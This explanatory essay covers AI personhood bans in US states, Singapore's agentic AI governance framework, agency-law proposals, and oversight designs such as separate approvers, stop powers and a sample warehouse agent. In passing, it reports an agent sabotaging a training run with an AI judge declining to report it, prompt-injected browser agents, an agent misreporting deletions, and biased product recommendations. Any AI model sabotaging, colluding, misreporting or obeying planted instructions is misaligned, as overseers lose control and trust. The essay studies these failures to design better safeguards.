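Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced preemptive bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Some of the bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious.

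| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals or the environment | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
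| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI legal personhood | Passed the House in March 2026 by 94 to 2, but did not become law |
| Ohio | Would declare AI non-sentient and stop it from owning property, marrying or managing a company | Committee hearings in autumn 2025; still pending in mid-2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Would deny AI legal personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
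| Wisconsin | Would have denied AI any legal rights or responsibilities | Did not become law |

The June entries come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December. Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, has said he may bring back some of his AI proposals, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

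The sponsors' reasons differ, and some are religious. Some of the laws are as much about rivers and animals as about software. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots appointed as chief executives and people trying to run chatbots for public office. Ohio's sponsor, Thad Claggett, is worried about liability and wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* reports.

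The Regulatory Review mainly criticizes these laws for having no expiry date and not requiring lawmakers to look at the science again. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding has changed. The laws are less permanent than this criticism implies, since a legislature can repeal them at any time. But someone has to campaign for repeal, whereas an expiry date would force lawmakers to decide whether to renew the laws.

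The bans change very little for someone an agent has harmed. No American court could make an AI system pay before they passed, and refusing to treat the system as a person doesn't establish which human or company is liable. Ohio's bill goes a little further. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, it would attribute any assets associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, though the developer, deployer and operator could be three different companies.

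The bans also don't prevent the method used in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. A business can set up a subsidiary with little money and have it run the agent. The subsidiary is already a legal person, so the business doesn't need the agent to be one. Ohio would stop the agent from serving as the subsidiary's director, but a human could hold that post and leave the decisions to the agent. The shop owners with €2 million of flood damage could then sue the subsidiary, but it might own no more than the €100,000 in the agent's fund.

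## Designs for governing agents: named owners, limited permissions and independent checks

Someone who sues over a flood caused by an agent can recover money only if the company behind the agent has it. The company can limit the risk beforehand by deciding what the agent can touch, who must approve its riskier actions and who can switch it off. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives advice on these decisions. It was published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's telecoms and media industries. The government launched the framework at Davos in January as the first comprehensive guide of its kind, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

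Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If a company ignored the framework and its agent harmed someone, a court might ask why it had not followed published advice on preventing such harm.

### Before an agent starts work

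IMDA says an organisation should first decide whether to use an agent at all, since ordinary software that follows fixed steps is sometimes better. The organisation should then estimate how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent can see sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or do things that nobody can undo. It is more likely if the task is complicated, the agent chooses its own steps, or the agent reads untrusted material such as web pages.

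Dayos, a company that sells business agents, asked similar questions about requests to its own IT department. About 60% were minor and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

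The password resets show how hard it is to judge whether an action is reversible. The company can easily change a password back, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, the impostor may have copied files in the meantime. So an organisation should also consider what could happen before anyone notices the mistake.

Next, the organisation limits what the agent can reach. IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Its permissions should expire, should not be transferable to other agents or users, and should not normally exceed those of the person it works for. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to delete files may still do so if it has access to the delete command.

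Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the data its payroll agent can use and the amount it can pay. Each month the human resources director issues the agent a cryptographic credential that specifies which employee records it may use and the maximum total it may pay out. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same hardware stores the salaries and bank details and gives the agent only reference numbers, so the agent can't leak them. These controls don't assess whether a payment within the limits is sensible, and they offer little protection if the director sets the ceiling too high.

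IMDA also recommends repeatedly testing agents on the whole task and checking whether they ask for approval when they should. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a web browser. One agent, meant to help people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application did not need. In another test, instructions planted in a chatbot's replies sometimes led the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA advises launching agents gradually after testing. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems.

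### Who is named and who approves

IMDA suggests that organisations divide responsibility for their agents. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. Contracts should settle what outside suppliers are responsible for. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports, makes a "use case owner" accountable for whether the system is appropriate and properly supervised.

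Each agent should have its own verifiable identity. IMDA would let an organisation tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, which is too loose. If the identity leads only to a department, there may be no particular person who has to explain what the agent did, and a supervising agent cannot answer for it at all. Schiavi's proposal is stricter. It requires a named human, limited authority, a power to interrupt the agent and a traceable chain of authorisation. An investigator could follow that chain from a payment to the permission that allowed it, and then to the person who granted that permission.

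IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the task. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

Tencent's coding agent, for example, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a type of command can last for the whole project. The longer approval spares the programmer repeated requests, but it also covers later commands that the programmer has never seen. Tencent therefore uses software to check for suspicious commands and ask again, even if the programmer has already approved that type.

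### Borrowing from the law of agency

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the law and economics of people who act for others, such as company directors and trustees. The person they act for, the principal, usually knows less than they do and cannot watch everything. The traditional remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt explains why each works poorly for AI agents. Bonuses and fines have little effect on software that does not value money. Monitoring is difficult when an agent works faster than people can follow. Many of an agent's mistakes come from a lack of competence, which better incentives would not fix.

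Kolt proposes three principles instead. One of these, inclusivity, means that an agent should serve a wider range of interests than its user's. For example, a company that supplied the agents on both sides of a sale would have to decide how each agent should treat the other's user. The law already requires trustees with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. But Kolt leaves open whose interests should prevail in a conflict, so the principle is not yet a rule that anyone could enforce.

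Visibility means people can find out what agents are doing. It requires agent identifiers, logs and real-time monitoring, and giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models.

Liability is the most developed of the three. Under agency law, a principal who exercises less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the harm the agent does. Applied directly to AI, this rule would reward companies for leaving their agents unsupervised. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This would often place liability on the developer, but not always, since a customer who switches off a safeguard could also have prevented the harm.

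Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents cannot perform the duties the law expects of a human agent. They concentrate on four:

- **Loyalty:** a human agent must put the principal's interests first. In one study they cite, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- **Disclosure:** the agent must tell the principal what matters. One AI agent said it had deleted some names that were still in its working context. AI agents also can't reliably predict what a job will cost, since the same model can use up to 30 times as much text processing on one attempt at a coding task as on another.
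- **Care:** the agent must be as competent as others in the same role. AI agents have no professional standard to meet. One started background processes with nothing to end them and left them running, though it could describe the risks when asked.
- **Obedience:** the agent must follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. AI agents fail at both, and often can't tell who is giving the instructions.

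Better models might correct some of these failings. But divided loyalty will be harder to remove, because the company that trains and runs a model has its own interests and shapes how the model behaves.

This critique weakens Kolt's argument less than it first appears to, because Kolt does not propose applying agency law to AI agents directly, and both agree that penalties won't deter the agents. Cheong and colleagues want records of who shaped a system at each stage, and of when a provider's rules overrode the user's goals. They also want sellers to tell customers plainly that an AI agent owes them no duty of loyalty. Such a warning would be more honest than much current marketing, but a seller might also use it to argue that customers should have expected less.

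### Separating the proposer from the approver

DeBardeleben's rule that no process should be the sole approver of its own proposals requires several separate roles. At the computing centre, one process might propose loosening the tolerance. A critic would review the proposal and the diagnostic evidence to judge whether the change would alter the scientific meaning of the run. A gate would hold sensitive changes for further approval, and the program that carried them out could work only in a restricted area. An auditor would later read the whole series of changes, because ten small changes may each look reasonable but together disable the check.

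A second copy of the same model does not provide an independent check on the first. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Models from different companies may also have the same blind spots, since the companies train them on similar material. Even reviewers with different blind spots can fail together if they all rely on one faulty tool.

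A reviewer needs different information, a different task or a different design from the agent it reviews. For some actions, the best reviewer is a very simple program. A program that rejects every payment above €500 cannot share an agent's reasoning or be persuaded by it, though it will miss a fraudulent payment of €499.

### Keeping every part stoppable

All these measures depend on an organisation wanting to control its own agent. Perez proposes legal duties and powers that would apply even when the organisation does not want to. Those who control the parts of an agentic system would have to remain able to stop the system at each point where a stop is possible. In an emergency, public authorities could order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as servers. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

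Perez also wants safeguards for when an attempt to stop an agent fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. He argues that failures in such complex systems are normal and that the law should plan for them. IMDA adds that staff may forget how to do a job after an agent takes it over. A company that plans to return to manual work in an emergency therefore has to keep some people in practice.

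### One agent in a refrigerated warehouse

Suppose a food wholesaler with 40 employees uses an agent to run its refrigerated warehouse. The agent reads stock records, adjusts the temperature of each room and buys produce. The limits below are invented, but they follow the approach IMDA recommends.

| Action | Limit built into the software | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock and temperature records | No access to customers' bank details | None |
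| Adjust a room's temperature | Within the safe range for its contents | None; staff check a weekly sample |
| Go outside that range | Held until approved | Food-safety manager |
| Order from an existing supplier | €500 per order and €3,000 per day | None |
| Place a larger order or use a new supplier | Held until approved | Purchasing manager |
| Change its own limits, alarms or logs | No access | Not available to the agent |

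The daily spending limit is there because an agent could otherwise split a large purchase into many small ones.

The operations manager is the agent's named owner. She decides what it may do and has to explain those decisions if something goes wrong. The two managers in the table answer for what they approve, and the contract makes the vendor responsible for the model and the harness.

The log records each action, the data behind it, the permission the agent used and the model version. For an approval, it also records who gave it and what that person saw. The agent can't alter the log. Refused requests stay in it because a series of them may be the earliest sign of trouble.

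Any shift supervisor can revoke the agent's access to the refrigeration controls and the payment account without asking permission. The system then cancels any unsent orders, and ordinary thermostats return each room to a fixed temperature. If the supervisor could only switch off the agent, a room might stay at whatever temperature the agent last set.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Perez found no law or policy that fully specifies when a stopped AI system may resume. IMDA's advice on managing changes is a useful guide, as it suggests a full review when an organisation changes the model or the agent's level of autonomy. At the warehouse, staff would first find the cause, check which orders had gone out and recreate the failure in a test system. They would then restore the agent's access in stages, first to records, then to the temperature controls and finally to the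 payment account. Someone who had not made the repair would check each step before the operations manager approved it.

### When approval becomes a formality

If the warehouse agent took 800 actions a day and a person spent one minute approving each, the approvals would take more than 13 hours. The staff would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. The limits in the table would settle most cases, leaving perhaps 20 requests a day for a person to decide, with enough time to think about each one.

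Reviewing even 20 requests can become routine. IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change a request and how quickly they respond. These figures are ambiguous, because someone who approves everything may be careless or may be supervising a very good agent. DeBardeleben recommends testing a deployment with a deliberately risky change to see whether the monitor catches it. The wholesaler could test its managers in the same way by occasionally sending them a harmless fake request that they should reject.

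### Whether the named person becomes a scapegoat

Naming an owner makes it easier to find someone to question, but also easier to blame that person for a failure they could not have prevented. Someone blamed in this way is called a "moral crumple zone", and the safety driver of a badly designed self-driving test car can become one.

Suppose the purchasing manager approves a bad order because the request left out a warning about the supplier. The log would show that she never saw the warning. She would still have to explain her decision, but the vendor that designed the request and the operations manager who chose the vendor would have to explain theirs too. A company should not name someone as the agent's owner if they lack the time to supervise it or the authority to stop it. It also should not punish people for stopping the agent when that turns out to have been unnecessary, or they will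 hesitate the next time.

### Abuse of a central stop

Perez recognises that a needless stop can do harm, since even stopping an escalator can injure its riders. An emergency power over servers could do much more damage. An official could use it against a company the government dislikes, or an attacker could forge an order. Shutting down a shared server might also stop the work of customers who had nothing to do with the agent.

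Such a law should therefore require the narrowest stop that would work, written reasons and a way to verify that an order is genuine. Orders should expire within days unless a court extends them. These conditions would not prevent every abuse, but officials would at least have to defend an order soon after giving it. To justify its order against Anthropic's models, the government pointed to a way around the safeguards, but Perez notes that it disclosed no specific national-security finding.

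### The cost to small companies

Few small companies can afford a separate critic, gate and auditor. DeBardeleben does not expect every company to have them, because a drafting assistant needs far less control than an agent that can change important records. A vendor can build approval rules into its product, as Tencent does, and spread the cost across its customers. If a product lacks proper logs or access controls, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or giving the agent less to do.

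Withholding a permission is often the easiest control. The wholesaler could let the agent draft orders and have an employee send them. This would give up some of the time the agent saves but remove most of the risk of unwanted purchases.

Legal rules can have unwanted effects. Kolt warns that if courts expect more care from specialised agents than from general ones, large developers may stop making specialised agents. Smaller companies with fewer resources would then make them, perhaps less safely.

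### Evidence that the measures work

There is little direct evidence that these measures prevent harm. IMDA's case studies usefully describe what companies do, but their figures mostly measure efficiency. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in software licences, and an agent from Cyber Sierra cut the time for a security questionnaire from over 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither figure shows whether the controls prevented any accidents. One company in the framework, Stability Solutions, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams, which may work well for the company but is hard to reconcile with least privilege.

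Tests provide better evidence about particular controls. The Singaporean trials exposed faults the agencies could try to correct. OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face break-in suggest that a different harness and instructions can greatly reduce attacks on outside systems. Anthropic's simulation is evidence against relying on a second model that shares the agent's outlook. Perez's study of past incidents shows that people seldom stop harmful systems with a built-in switch, but it cannot show how many incidents a better switch would have prevented.

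Customers can't easily overcome this lack of evidence by comparing products. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents based on public information and correspondence with their developers, found that most developers disclose little about safety, testing or effects on society. The wholesaler could test an agent in its own warehouse but would have to take the vendor's word for much of what it couldn't test there.
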